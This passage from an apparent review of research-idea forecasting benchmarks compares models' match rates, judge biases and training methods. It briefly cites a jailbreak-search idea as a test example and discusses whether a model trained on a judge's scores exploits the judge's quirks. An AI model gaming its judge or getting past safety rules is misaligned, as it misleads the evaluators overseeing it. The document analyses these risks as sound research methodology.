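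### The trouble with shared words

Older automatic metrics compare the two texts directly, without a judge. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the proposal gives precision, and by the length of the target text gives recall. BERTScore compares individual words using numerical representations of their meaning in context, so it can give credit for synonyms.

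Ajith and colleagues scored the same proposals with all three metrics:

| Text submitted as the proposal | LACER | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the same arXiv category | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random input reference | 4.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5's idea | 5.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
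| Paraphrase of the target paper | 10.00 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A random input reference scores higher than GPT-5's idea on precision under both older metrics, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. On ROUGE-L precision, even a random paper from the same category, which may have nothing to do with the target, scores higher than GPT-5's idea. On recall, GPT-5's idea ties with the reference under ROUGE-L and beats it under BERTScore.

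Length explains part of this. GPT-5's ROUGE-L precision is 0.11 and its recall is 0.16. The two differ only in what they divide by, so these scores imply that its abstracts are something like 40% or 50% longer than the real ones. A long abstract loses precision even when it contains the right idea. GPT-4's longer answers also lowered its automatic scores in *SciMON*. The metrics also have a narrow range, with almost all scores except the paraphrase's between 0.11 and 0.21.

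### Broad ideas match more easily

An LLM judge can recognize the same idea in different words, but it can wrongly accept a vague proposal. For example, "detect unanswerable questions from a language model's internal activations" fits the target paper on linear directions from the worked example earlier. It also fits *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, which was already among the input references, and probably many other papers. A judge that looks for a shared core direction could well accept this proposal, but would more easily reject a more specific one that named the wrong mechanism.

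In IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark from *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model sees the machine learning papers on a topic, such as medical imaging, up to a cutoff date and proposes five ideas. The benchmark compares these ideas with the papers researchers posted on that topic over roughly the next four months, rather than with a single target paper. It has 624 test cases, covering 52 topics at 12 monthly cutoffs.

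For each idea, a search by similarity of meaning finds the ten closest later papers. A judge compares the idea with each of these and gives three scores from 0 to 3, for the problem (P), the method (M) and specificity (S), meaning how far the paper carries out the idea's particular core. The idea matches if

P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2

and each paper can support only one idea. Hit@5 then has its usual meaning, and "Precision@5", the share of the five ideas that match, is the counterpart of Match rate.

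One example shows what the specificity score adds. The idea was to search automatically, with planned tactics, for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are conversations that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Two later papers each received 3 for the problem and 2 for the method, so both would have counted as matches without the specificity score. The paper that used seven predefined attacks received a 2 for specificity and counted as a match. The other, whose system discovered attack strategies from scratch, received a 1 and did not count as one.

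Even with this safeguard, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, oddly beat OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1. Given a short summary of the recent literature, Qwen2.5-7B had a Hit@5 of 0.949 and GPT-4.1 had 0.756. Given recent abstracts instead, they scored 0.571 and 0.487.

Li and colleagues then had 832 forecasts assessed for breadth without any knowledge of which had matched, and found that the Qwen2.5 forecasts were broader. They do not estimate how much of the lead this explains. The lead persisted under a stricter specificity threshold for several of the methods they tested, which is some evidence that breadth does not fully explain it. But a broad idea still has an advantage under a stricter threshold, which only requires closer agreement with whichever paper matches best.

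Broad ideas should have less of an advantage when there is a single target paper. In IdeaForecastBench an idea can match any of about 313 later papers on average, so a broad idea has a good chance of fitting at least one, while in the reconstruction benchmarks it has to fit one particular paper. But the references tell the model the subject, so a broad idea about that subject will often be compatible with the target. Li and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat here. Raters who haven't seen the target papers could score each model's proposals for breadth, to check whether models with higher Match rates also make broader proposals.

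### Lenient judges and self-judging

Ajith and colleagues scored 1,000 papers with LACER twice, once with GPT-5 as the judge and once with Claude Opus 4.5. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of averages and conclude that the choice of judge doesn't much affect their comparisons. However, two judges can rank ideas in a similar order and still disagree about how large the differences are.

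That correlation covers ten rows and depends heavily on the two extremes. Both judges score the paraphrase of the target paper near 10 and the copied reference a little above 4. Recomputing the correlation for the eight language models alone gives about 0.76. The gaps between models are also smaller when Opus 4.5 is the judge. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 0.92 points (5.66 to 4.74) with GPT-5 as the judge, but by only 0.12 (4.65 to 4.53) with Opus 4.5.

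GPT-5 ranked its own ideas first of the eight, while Opus 4.5 ranked its own sixth. This fits the worry that a model may favor text that resembles its own, but it's weak evidence, since GPT-5 may be better at the task or better at noticing small differences. *Sci-Reasoning* is more exposed to this problem because its only judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the four models being compared. GPT-5.2 came third, so any favoritism was not enough to put it first, but a different judge might have ranked it lower.

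In GIANTS, gemini-3-pro wrote the final version of the reference answers, judges the proposals, and is one of the models being tested. Despite these roles, it scored about the same as Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model. He-Yueya and colleagues were more worried about GIANTS-4B, because they trained it to maximize a judge's scores, and a model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's quirks. They therefore used gemini-2.5-flash as the judge in training and kept gemini-3-pro for the test. The two Gemini models come from the same company and may share some quirks, so a second test judge, Qwen3-14B, is useful. GIANTS-4B ranked first with both test judges.

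Chen and colleagues never let a model judge its own hypotheses. Each model's Match rate is the average over the other six models as judges, and for their four strongest models they also report an average over the other three. But this creates a subtler bias, because each model has a different set of judges and some judges are more lenient than others. They found that the Claude and GPT judges accept more matches than the Kimi and GLM judges, at least on the stronger hypotheses, where the judges disagree most.

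Suppose all four models propose equally good hypotheses, and that the Claude and GPT judges accept 30% of them while the Kimi and GLM judges accept 10% (these numbers are invented). Claude's hypotheses go to GPT, Kimi and GLM, and their average Match rate is 16.7%. Kimi's go to Claude, GPT and GLM, and average 23.3%. Kimi scores higher only because its average leaves out its own strict judgments. With six judges instead of three, the bias is smaller but still works against models that are lenient judges. Chen and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.8 first among single models, so the bias may have narrowed its lead. Reporting each judge's scores separately, as Li and colleagues do with their two judges, would let readers compare models on the same judge.

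## How often do current models recover the published idea?

Current models rarely recover the published idea in a single attempt. In Reconstruction, about 8 of every 100 hypotheses from the best single model match the published idea of a recent machine learning paper. On the benchmarks that rate similarity, the average proposal has the right subject but misses the central mechanism. Most of these results are for models that answer one prompt, without tools, special training or review by other models.

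The scores cannot be ranked against each other. Each benchmark has its own target papers, input references, scale and judge, and no model appears in all five.

### Match rates on ICML 2026 papers

The most recent figures come from Chen and colleagues, who ran seven models in July 2026. Each model proposed 600 hypotheses for the 120 machine learning papers.

| Model | Released | Match rate, machine learning | Match rate, average of six fields |
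|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | July 2026 | 7.6% | 12.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3.4% | 6.3% |

The top score corresponds to about 49 matches in 600 hypotheses, and the bottom score to about 20. The order of the first four models is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues had each of their four strongest models judged only by the other three, Kimi K3 moved into first place with 9.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.8%. Resampling the 120 papers gave a 95% confidence interval of 7.3% to 11.3% for Kimi's score. The gaps among the top four are smaller than the width of that interval. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably worse than all four.

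One match was for *How much do language models memorize?*, which separates what a model has stored about its particular training data from what it has learned about language in general. The paper removes any possibility of general learning, so that whatever the model retains must be memorized, and estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 proposed training models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and counting the bits they store per parameter. All the judges accepted this as a match, though it gave no figure for the capacity. The paper had been public since 2025, before the knowledge cutoff that Chen and colleagues estimate for Kimi K3, so Kimi may have remembered it.

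A rejected physics proposal was also fairly close to the published idea. The target paper studies a magnon condensate, in which many tiny magnetic waves in a material come to behave as one. It tracks how a single condensate acquires a definite phase, meaning that its waves fall into step. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed preparing two condensates separately and looking for interference where they overlap, which would also be evidence of a definite phase. The judges unanimously rejected it. Their instructions exclude "a related but alternate approach", and this is a different experiment on a closely related question. Under this rule, misses range from proposals close to the published idea to vague summaries of the references.

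The best single model under the three-judge arrangement had a success@5 of 38.9% on the machine learning papers.

### Why does machine learning score lowest?

All seven models had their lowest Match rate on machine learning, although Qwen3.7-Max scored only 0.2 points lower there than on medicine. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 14.0% and 15.0% on the other five fields and little more than half that on machine learning. Chen and colleagues offer no explanation, and the ones that follow are conjectures.

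The ICML papers may have worse reference lists. Requiring three usable references excluded 18 ICML orals but only two papers from the other five fields combined. If the databases cover machine learning citations poorly, the ICML papers that stayed in may also have shorter lists that lack some important references. Publishing the number of references per paper in each field would show whether the lists are shorter.

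The four strongest models also wrote shorter hypotheses in machine learning, averaging 45 words compared with 53 to 67 in the other fields. A short hypothesis has less room for the mechanism, and the judges reject proposals that are "overly generic". But length doesn't explain much about the other fields, since astronomy has the longest hypotheses and its Match rates are no higher than those in physics or medicine.

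The other fields might also be easier because some of their papers, which come from Nature-family journals, test a prediction already in the literature. The condensate paper, for example, confirms a central prediction of the theory of condensation. A bibliography can point quite directly to an open question of this sort. Many machine learning papers instead propose a new method for a known problem, and the same references could support many different methods.

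GIANTS allows a partial check because it applies one procedure to papers from many fields. The small model Qwen3-4B scored lowest on computer vision (4.28 out of 10) and second lowest on language (4.50). Its score on general machine learning and AI (4.77) was close to its overall average and to its physics score (4.82). This is some evidence that parts of machine learning are harder to predict, but the gap is much smaller than in Reconstruction. Much of the gap in Reconstruction probably comes from how its collections were assembled.

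### Hit@10 on NeurIPS 2025 papers

The *Sci-Reasoning* team tested four models, all released in 2025, on 77 orals from NeurIPS 2025. A search engine retrieved the content of each target paper's predecessors, and the model wrote ten ideas from it. The shares of papers with at least one match were:

- 49.35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 42.86% for Claude Opus 4
- 38.89% for GPT-5.2
- 29.87% for Claude Sonnet 4

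Two decimal places suggest more precision than 77 papers can give. The standard error of the top score is

√(0.4935 × 0.5065 / 77) ≈ 0.057

and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 11 points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate on papers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 61%. It matched 38 papers and Claude Opus 4 matched 33, so a lead of five papers separates first from second. Only the gap between first and last, 15 papers, is clearly larger than chance would usually produce.

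GPT-5.2's score of 38.89% doesn't match any whole number of papers out of 77, since 30 papers would give 38.96%. It does match 28 out of 72, so five papers are probably missing from GPT-5.2's run, perhaps because the model returned no usable answer. *Sci-Reasoning* doesn't mention this. On the full set, GPT-5.2 would score 36.4% if it missed all five papers, and 42.9%, tying with Claude Opus 4, if it matched all five. The omission therefore makes little difference to the ranking.

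The experiment can't establish the "natural predictability ceiling" that the team infers from the top score and takes as evidence that some of what researchers do is truly creative. Establishing a ceiling would require scores to stop rising as models improve or make more attempts, and the team tested four models with ten attempts each. A model with twenty attempts would almost certainly match more papers.

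### Converting ten guesses into one

An overall rate of 49% and a rate of 8% per hypothesis look very different, but much of the difference comes from the number of attempts. For independent ideas that each match with probability p,

Hit@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten ideas per paper were independent, each would need only a 6.6% chance of being right, or about one in fifteen, to match about half of the papers (1 − 0.934^10 ≈ 49%). The same calculation gives 5.4% per idea for Claude Opus 4, 4.8% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. These all lie within the range of 3.4% to 8.2% that Chen and colleagues found for machine learning.

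Reconstruction reports both measures, so its results can test the formula. In machine learning, the best single model's Match rate of 9.3% predicts a success@5 of 38.6%, and the actual figure was 38.9%. Across all 643 papers, a Match rate of 14.6% predicts 54.6%, and the actual figure was 55.1%. The formula is less accurate in medicine, where it predicts 57.7% and the actual figure was 66.2%.

The agreement may also be partly luck, because the formula can fail in two ways that work in opposite directions. Some papers are much easier to guess than others, which concentrates the matches on a few papers and lowers success@5. But a model told to write distinct hypotheses is less likely to match twice on the same paper, which spreads the matches out and raises success@5. The balance could be different with ten ideas. If half of the papers were impossible to guess and each idea had a 13.2% chance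 of matching on the rest, the average chance would still be 6.6%, but Hit@10 would be only 38%.

If the conversion is right, the two headline figures are compatible and are not evidence of a sixfold difference in ability. The 2025 models in *Sci-Reasoning* could still have been weaker than the 2026 models in Reconstruction and achieved a comparable result, because their task was easier. They saw only selected predecessors and faced a looser definition of a match.

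### Average similarity scores

The other three benchmarks report an average rating. Ajith and colleagues tested several models on PreScience papers from October 2024 to September 2025, using LACER with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 itself scored 5.64, GPT-5.2 5.60, OpenAI's o3 5.49, Claude Opus 4.5 5.04, Claude Sonnet 4.5 5.03 and GPT-4o 4.71.

Measured from the copied reference's 4.31 to the paraphrase's 10, GPT-5 covers

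(5.64 − 4.31) / (10 − 4.31) ≈ 23%

of the distance. Claude Opus 4.5 covers about 13% and GPT-4o about 7%.

It is unclear how many papers GPT-5's score of 5.64 is based on. According to the main text, the tests of GPT-5 with different inputs, including the one that produced this score, cover the full test set of 52,836 papers, but the appendix gives 500. The reported margin of ±0.06 is too wide for the full set, even if the scores were spread as widely as the scale allows, and rather narrow for 500 papers, so the true number may be in the low thousands. With any of these sample sizes, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is too large to be noise.

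This kind of average can't be converted into a recovery rate. A model with an average of 5.64 might score 5 or 6 on almost every proposal and never recover the idea. It might also score 9 on 15% of its proposals, like the agent's proposal on unanswerable questions, and average about 5 on the rest, and so recover the idea fairly often. Publishing the share of proposals that score 8 or more would distinguish these cases.

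GIANTS has the largest test with a clearly stated size, 7,504 papers. He-Yueya and colleagues report average scores out of ten of 4.75 for Qwen3-4B, 4.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.43 for Gemini 3 Pro, and describe the three as performing similarly. The averages are close, but each has a standard error of only 0.03, so the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, is too large to be explained by sampling error.

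Qwen3-4B probably doesn't understand research better than the Gemini models. One possible reason for the result is the scoring prompt, which tells the judge to lower the rating of any statement that "proposes a new framework/direction". A stronger model asked for a research insight may be more likely to propose something new, whereas the reference answer explains how two existing papers fit together. Another possible reason is temperature. The Gemini models ran at 0, which makes a model choose its most likely words, and Qwen3-4B ran at 0.6. He-Yueya and colleagues did not test either explanation.

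On the judge's scale, a 3 or 4 means a proposal shares the topic but not the insight, and a 5 or 6 means it partly overlaps but misses at least one core mechanism. All three averages are near the boundary between these descriptions. The 4.75 here can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 4.71 on LACER because the scales have different anchors. The main results for GIANTS include no copied-reference baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 4.75 a model could get by restating its input.

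AI Idea Bench 2025 has the oldest results. Qiu and colleagues tested four systems that wrap a language model in several rounds of searching, drafting and revising, so these are not plain single-model scores. All four ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The judge rated the better of two ideas on a five-point scale:

| System | Topic match, motivation | Idea match, motivation | Idea match, experimental plan |
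|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist | 5.00 | 3.59 | 2.73 |
| VirSci | 4.97 | 2.94 | 2.12 |
| AI-Researcher | 4.99 | 2.81 | 2.02 |
| SciPIP | 4.99 | 2.44 | not scored |

Idea scores are lower for experimental plans than for motivations. The reason someone would want a better method is easier to guess than the steps of the method they built.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show why the benchmarks can't be combined into one ranking. It came first of four models on *Sci-Reasoning* but finished behind a 4-billion-parameter model on GIANTS. Both results may be correct, because *Sci-Reasoning* tests whether a model can find a paper's main contribution in ten attempts, while GIANTS tests whether it can explain the link between two papers in one attempt. Comparing the benchmarks would require running the same few models on all of them, ideally with one judge scoring all the proposals.

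### Do newer models score higher?

PreScience provides the best evidence because the two-judge comparison by Ajith and colleagues includes six OpenAI models. The models below are in order of release, from May 2024 to December 2025.

| Text submitted as the proposal | LACER, GPT-5 as judge | LACER, Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random input reference | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.53 |
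| GPT-4.1 | 5.11 | 4.60 |
| o3 | 5.50 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.39 | 4.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| Paraphrase of the target paper | 10.00 | 9.79 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, models improve clearly up to GPT-5 and not afterwards. On a scale where a copied reference scores 0% and a paraphrase scores 100%, GPT-4o scores 8% and GPT-5.2 scores 23%. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the same two models score 8% and 11%. Newer models score higher with both judges, but the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on the judge.

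Ajith and colleagues found that LACER agreed with their expert rankings about equally well whichever model was the judge, but those rankings included no proposals from GPT-5 or its successors. Deciding between the judges would require experts to compare proposals from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 for the same papers without knowing which model wrote them.

The other benchmarks provide little evidence about whether newer models do better. GIANTS has one pair of successive models from the same developer, and the newer one did worse. He-Yueya and colleagues conclude from this that frontier models are not getting better at the task simply through scaling. Two models are weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since the scoring prompt may penalize the newer one's style. In *Sci-Reasoning*, the most recent model, GPT-5.2, came third of four.

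In Reconstruction, three of the four earliest releases have the three lowest scores in machine learning, but the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, has the highest. The seven models come from seven developers and were released within five months, so differences between developers could easily hide a trend over time or create a false one. Newer models also usually have later knowledge cutoffs, so they may have been trained on more of the target papers.

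Reconstruction's design would make it fairly simple to properly compare older and newer models from one developer. Chen and colleagues store a fixed bibliography for each paper, so they could give every model the same input and use the same judges. Their July 2026 results already need updating because developers have since released stronger models. The 2025 results on the other benchmarks are even less informative about what the best models can do now.

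## What raises the score?

The largest reported gain over a single model comes from a system in which four models write ideas, criticize each other's ideas and vote on the best one. On machine learning papers, it raises the Match rate from 9.3% to 22.9%. Giving one model more to read has helped only slightly. Training a small model on the task has helped a good deal, though it isn't clear what that model learned.

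### Four models, twenty ideas, five winners

Chen and colleagues built the system from the four models with the highest average Match rates in Reconstruction: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models read the same references as in the single-model test and cannot search the web. For each target paper, the system works as follows:

1. Each model writes five distinct hypotheses, which makes 20.
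2. The system sorts them into five groups of four, putting every model's first hypothesis in one group, every model's second in another, and so on. The grouping depends only on the order in which the models listed their ideas, so the four ideas in a group may have little in common.
3. The other models review each hypothesis against the references, and its author may revise it.
4. Each group holds a tournament, which produces one winner.
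5. The five winners become the final answer. For each winner, the three models that didn't write it judge whether it matches the target paper.

The tournament uses the Swiss system, which pairs candidates with similar scores and avoids rematches. With four candidates and three rounds, every candidate normally meets every other. The two models that wrote neither hypothesis judge each match. They choose the hypothesis that better fits the references, without seeing the target paper. They vote twice, with the order of the hypotheses reversed the second time, in case a model favors whichever text comes first. This adds up to 120 votes per paper.

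Across all 643 papers in six fields, the Match rate rises from 14.6% for the best single model to 35.6%.

### Why success@5 hardly moves

On machine learning papers, success@5 rose only from 38.9% to 40.1%. If the system's five hypotheses were independent guesses, each with a 22.9% chance of matching, success@5 would be

1 − (1 − 0.229)^5 ≈ 73%

The gap means that the matches are concentrated on the same papers. Dividing the Match rate by success@5 gives a rough estimate of how many hypotheses match on papers with at least one match. The single model matched with about 1.2 of its five hypotheses on these papers, and the four-model system with nearly three. So the system mostly adds matches on papers that a single model could already match.

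This is expected, because the five separate tournaments use the same question and references and so will tend to favor the same answer. No step compares the winners of different groups, so two models' versions of the same idea can both win.

Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring. A model may not judge a winner that it wrote, so each judge sees an average of only 3.75 of the system's five hypotheses, while the judges of a single model see all five. This lowers the chance of finding a match. But 3.75 independent guesses would still succeed about 62% of the time, so repetition among the hypotheses explains most of the gap.

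A researcher who reads one suggestion picked at random therefore does much better with the four-model system. A researcher who reads all five does about equally well with the system or the best single model, and slightly better with the single model in chemistry and medicine, where its success@5 was higher by 1.6 and 1.2 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared the system on each paper with whichever of the four single models did best on it. This is a demanding comparison, because the best model is chosen after the scores are known. Across all fields, the system won on 343 papers, lost on 160 and tied on 140. On the machine learning papers it won 50, lost 35 and tied 35, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The evidence for the system is therefore weakest in machine learning, the field that most of the other benchmarks cover.

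### Did the models choose better or rewrite better?

The system starts with 20 hypotheses and keeps five, while a single model writes five and keeps them all, so some of the gain could come from having more to choose from. To see how much, Chen and colleagues tried several ways of choosing five from the 20 unreviewed, unrevised hypotheses that the same four models had written in the single-model test.

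| How the five hypotheses are chosen | Match rate, machine learning | Match rate, all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All five from the best single model | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| At random, one per group (expected value) | 8.5% | 12.6% |
| The best in each group, knowing the judges' verdicts | 22.0% | 30.8% |
| The best five of all 20, knowing the judges' verdicts | 31.3% | 44.5% |
| The four-model system | 22.9% | 35.6% |

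The rows that rely on the judges' verdicts are ceilings, because no real selector has that information. The four-model system picks one winner per group, so it should not beat the 22.0% ceiling if it only selects among unrevised hypotheses. It beats the ceiling by 0.9 points on machine learning and 4.8 points overall.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that review and selection together add something beyond choosing from a larger pool. Most of the gain probably comes from revision, since voters who can't see the target paper must fall well short of perfect selection. The different judging arrangements are a less likely explanation, because each hypothesis has the same three judges in both settings.

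The voters can badly misjudge a hypothesis. For the paper on how a magnon condensate acquires its phase, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed heating the region between two condensates with a laser to control how they exchange particles. This hypothesis won every vote in its group, but all three final judges rejected it.

Revision also made the hypotheses much longer. On machine learning papers they average 93 words, compared with 45 in the single-model test and 182 for the target papers' titles and abstracts. The extra words may improve the hypotheses by supplying the mechanism that a short one leaves out. They may also cover more possibilities, which makes a judge more likely to find a match. For example, Kimi K3's idea about memorization became a plan to measure three kinds of stored information while varying the model's size, the amount of data, the length of training and the numerical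 precision. The judges accepted both versions, so this case doesn't distinguish between the two effects. Running the system with a word limit would help separate them.

The most important missing test is to have a single model write 20 hypotheses and put them through the same review, tournament and judging. Chen and colleagues say they plan to run it. Without it, we can't tell whether four different models do better than one model with four times as many attempts. The comparison also doesn't account for cost. In addition, the team chose its four models using the same papers on which it then tested the system.

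Nine of the ten authors work at a company called Prentis AI. The system is part of AI-Professor, a project they ultimately want to use to generate new research ideas. They have an interest in the result, although they list most of these objections themselves and call the gain an "observed association".

### Giving the model more to read

Ajith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the target paper's influential references and tested whether adding other material, in various combinations, improved its results on PreScience. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.06.

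| Added to the input references | LACER |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.64 |
| Related earlier papers | 5.59 |
| Earlier papers by the target paper's authors | 5.72 |
| Citation counts | 5.37 |
| Related papers and the authors' papers | 5.74 |
| Related papers, the authors' papers and citation counts | 5.61 |
| Search tools, used by an agent | 5.86 |

The related papers made no clear difference to the score. Ajith and colleagues found them by searching for the nearest neighbors of the input references, so the papers probably repeat much of what the references already cover.

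The authors' earlier papers raised the score a little. They provide information about the people rather than the problem. Two teams could take the same references in different directions, and a team that has spent two years on the internal representations of language models will probably continue to study them. Using this information makes a model better at forecasting what a particular group will publish, which is not quite the same as making it better at research.

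Adding citation counts lowered the score by 0.27, more than any other addition raised it. The counts appear to be the citations the target paper would receive in its first 12 months, which no forecaster could know. Ajith and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can't make use of such numbers. It may also have misused them, for instance by writing a more ambitious abstract for a paper it knew would be popular, but the researchers did not test this.

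The agent did best, at about three times the cost of a plain prompt. It gained 0.22 points, less than a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the same judge. The agent could look up the authors' earlier work, which may account for almost half of its gain. The rest could come from choosing what to read, or just from having several rounds to think. Testing an agent with the same number of rounds but no search tools would separate these explanations.

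### Training on the judge's score

He-Yueya and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-4B, by training it on 10,335 examples from GIANTS. The examples all came from language processing papers published before July 2023, and the test papers were all published later.

They began with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. One version learned to write the reference insight from the summaries of the two earlier papers. Another also learned to write out the reasoning first, using explanations that gemini-3-pro wrote after being given the answer. The average similarity score rose from 4.75 to 5.01 with the first version and 5.05 with the second.

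The results in PreScience are even less encouraging for this kind of training. Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, which then scored 4.03 and 3.99 on LACER, below the 4.31 for copying an input reference. They don't report the models' scores before training, so the training may still have helped.

He-Yueya and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each pair of earlier papers, the model writes eight insights. A judge, gemini-2.5-flash, compares each one with the reference insight and gives it a score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, converts each reward into an advantage over the rest of the group:

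advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the eight insights score 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the insight that scored 8 has an advantage of about +2.1 and the one that scored 3 has about −1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write insights like the 8 and less likely to write ones like the 3. The model learns only which of its attempts came closest to the reference insight, which it never sees.

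The resulting model, GIANTS-4B, averages 5.97 from the separate test judge, 0.92 points above the better of the two supervised models. On the test papers that share no input paper with the training data, GIANTS-4B scores 6.11 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 4.57, the 34% lead He-Yueya and colleagues report in their abstract.

That percentage overstates the result. Gemini 3 Pro was the weakest model in the comparison, and GIANTS-4B's lead over the untrained Qwen3-4B on the same papers is 25%. Percentages also depend on where a scale starts, and the judge's scale starts at 1. On that scale, the average insight still only partly overlaps with the published one.

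### Better ideas or better phrasing?

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to combine papers, or it may learn to write the sort of text that gets high scores. Several results suggest that the improvement is real. Two PhD students rated 30 pairs of insights and found GIANTS-4B closer to the published insight than Qwen3-4B in 89.7% of the pairs they didn't score as ties. The figure for the LLM judge, gemini-3-pro, was 71.4%. If GIANTS-4B had mainly learned to exploit quirks of LLM judges, the judge would probably have favored it more often than the students did. However, its lead was somewhat smaller when Qwen3-14B was the judge.

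In a separate study of 15 pairs, two PhD students rated GIANTS-4B's insights as conceptually clearer than Qwen3-4B's and about equally complex to carry out. He-Yueya and colleagues also used SciJudge-30B, which another team trained to predict which of two research abstracts will get more citations. They gave it each pair in both orders and dropped the inconsistent verdicts. It chose GIANTS-4B's insight in 68% of the remaining comparisons. SciJudge-30B isn't given the published insight, so its choices don't depend on the similarity score. But clear, confident writing could raise both a clarity rating and a predicted citation count without making the idea more accurate.

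GIANTS-4B scored 1.00 points higher than Qwen3-4B on language papers, the only field it trained on, and gained more on robotics (1.47) and quantitative biology (1.48). It can't have learned much about biology from language papers, so it must have learned something general. This could be a way of connecting two papers, or it could be the format of the reference insights, which gemini-3-pro rewrote with the same prompt for every field.

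One of the printed examples suggests that the score reflects both a better answer and a closer fit to the judge's instructions. One input paper reports large gains from very deep networks in reinforcement learning. The other attributes language models' improvement with size to how they pack many features into few dimensions. Qwen3-4B generated a long comparison of the two, ending with the claim that a common concept could unify them. GIANTS-4B generated a testable hypothesis, that the deeper networks also pack features together and that this is why they generalize better. The judge's instructions also favor this answer, because they lower the rating for making generalizations or leaving out a mechanism.

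Two simple experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would give Gemini 3 Pro a few reference insights as examples of the expected form before it answers. If most of GIANTS-4B's lead disappeared, the lead was largely due to form. The second would score GIANTS-4B's insights against the reference insights of other papers in the same field. If training raised those scores too, some of the gain is unrelated to the particular papers.

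### Training for other goals

Training can also reward a model for the quality of its ideas instead of their resemblance to a published one. *MindFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to choose how a language model thinks about each topic. The controller picks from seven routines, such as critical thinking, analogy, or asking what would happen if a key assumption were false, and arranges them in a sequence. During training, the system produces several ideas on the same topic, and an LLM judge compares each idea with a benchmark chosen from among them on six qualities, including novelty and feasibility. The reward is based on the resulting ranking, minus a penalty for cost.

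Liu and colleagues took their data from AI Idea Bench 2025, so they could compare generated ideas with the published ones. LLM judges called MindFlow's motivation more novel than the published one in 74% of comparisons, compared with 29% for plain generation with a single prompt. Resemblance to the published idea hardly differed between methods. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the best of several proposals matches the published method, MindFlow scored 0.665, AI-Scientist 0.663 and plain generation 0.642. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, but the difference between the top two is almost certainly too small to matter.

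GIANTS-4B, by contrast, was rewarded for similarity, and its similarity scores rose a lot. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because MindFlow trains only the controller and uses a different measure. But they suggest that training a system to produce ideas that judges like does little to help it recover published ones. SciThinker-4B's results are consistent with this. Its developers trained it to propose ideas likely to attract citations, and it scored well below GIANTS-4B on GIANTS even when it could read both input papers.

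The reference ideas in MindFlow may also contain errors. The only one that Liu and colleagues print in full describes a paper on generating 3D objects, but its dataset and metric entries describe a theoretical paper on step-by-step reasoning in language models. If many records mix two papers this way, the matching scores are noisier than they look.

Ajith and colleagues cite *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) as close to their own approach. It introduces a "Future Alignment Score", which measures how closely a proposal resembles papers that appeared later. The system under test gets a research question and up to five earlier papers that inspired a target paper. A search then finds the ten later papers closest in meaning to its proposal, and GPT-4.1-mini rates the resemblance from 1 to 10. The paper's team fine-tuned three open models of 7 to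 14 billion parameters on proposals it had constructed from 2,823 papers from 2024, and tested them on 819 papers from 2025.

Unlike the GIANTS reward, this score gives credit for an idea that the target paper's authors didn't have, if another group published it. Like IdeaForecastBench, though, it may favor broad proposals, because many later papers will resemble them.

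## Could the model have seen the paper in training?

Any of these scores could partly reflect the model remembering the target paper. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, but both the publication date and the cutoff are hard to determine. The checks run so far suggest that memory does not account for most matches, but the samples of machine learning papers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

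### Two uncertain dates

Authors often post a paper on arXiv months before a conference accepts it. Of the 120 ICML 2026 orals in Reconstruction, 35 were public before 2026. Chen and colleagues therefore date each paper by its earliest appearance in arXiv or two other scholarly databases. Even this date can be too late. For example, ICLR publishes its submissions online, including rejected ones, and a rejected paper may reappear at ICML under a new title.

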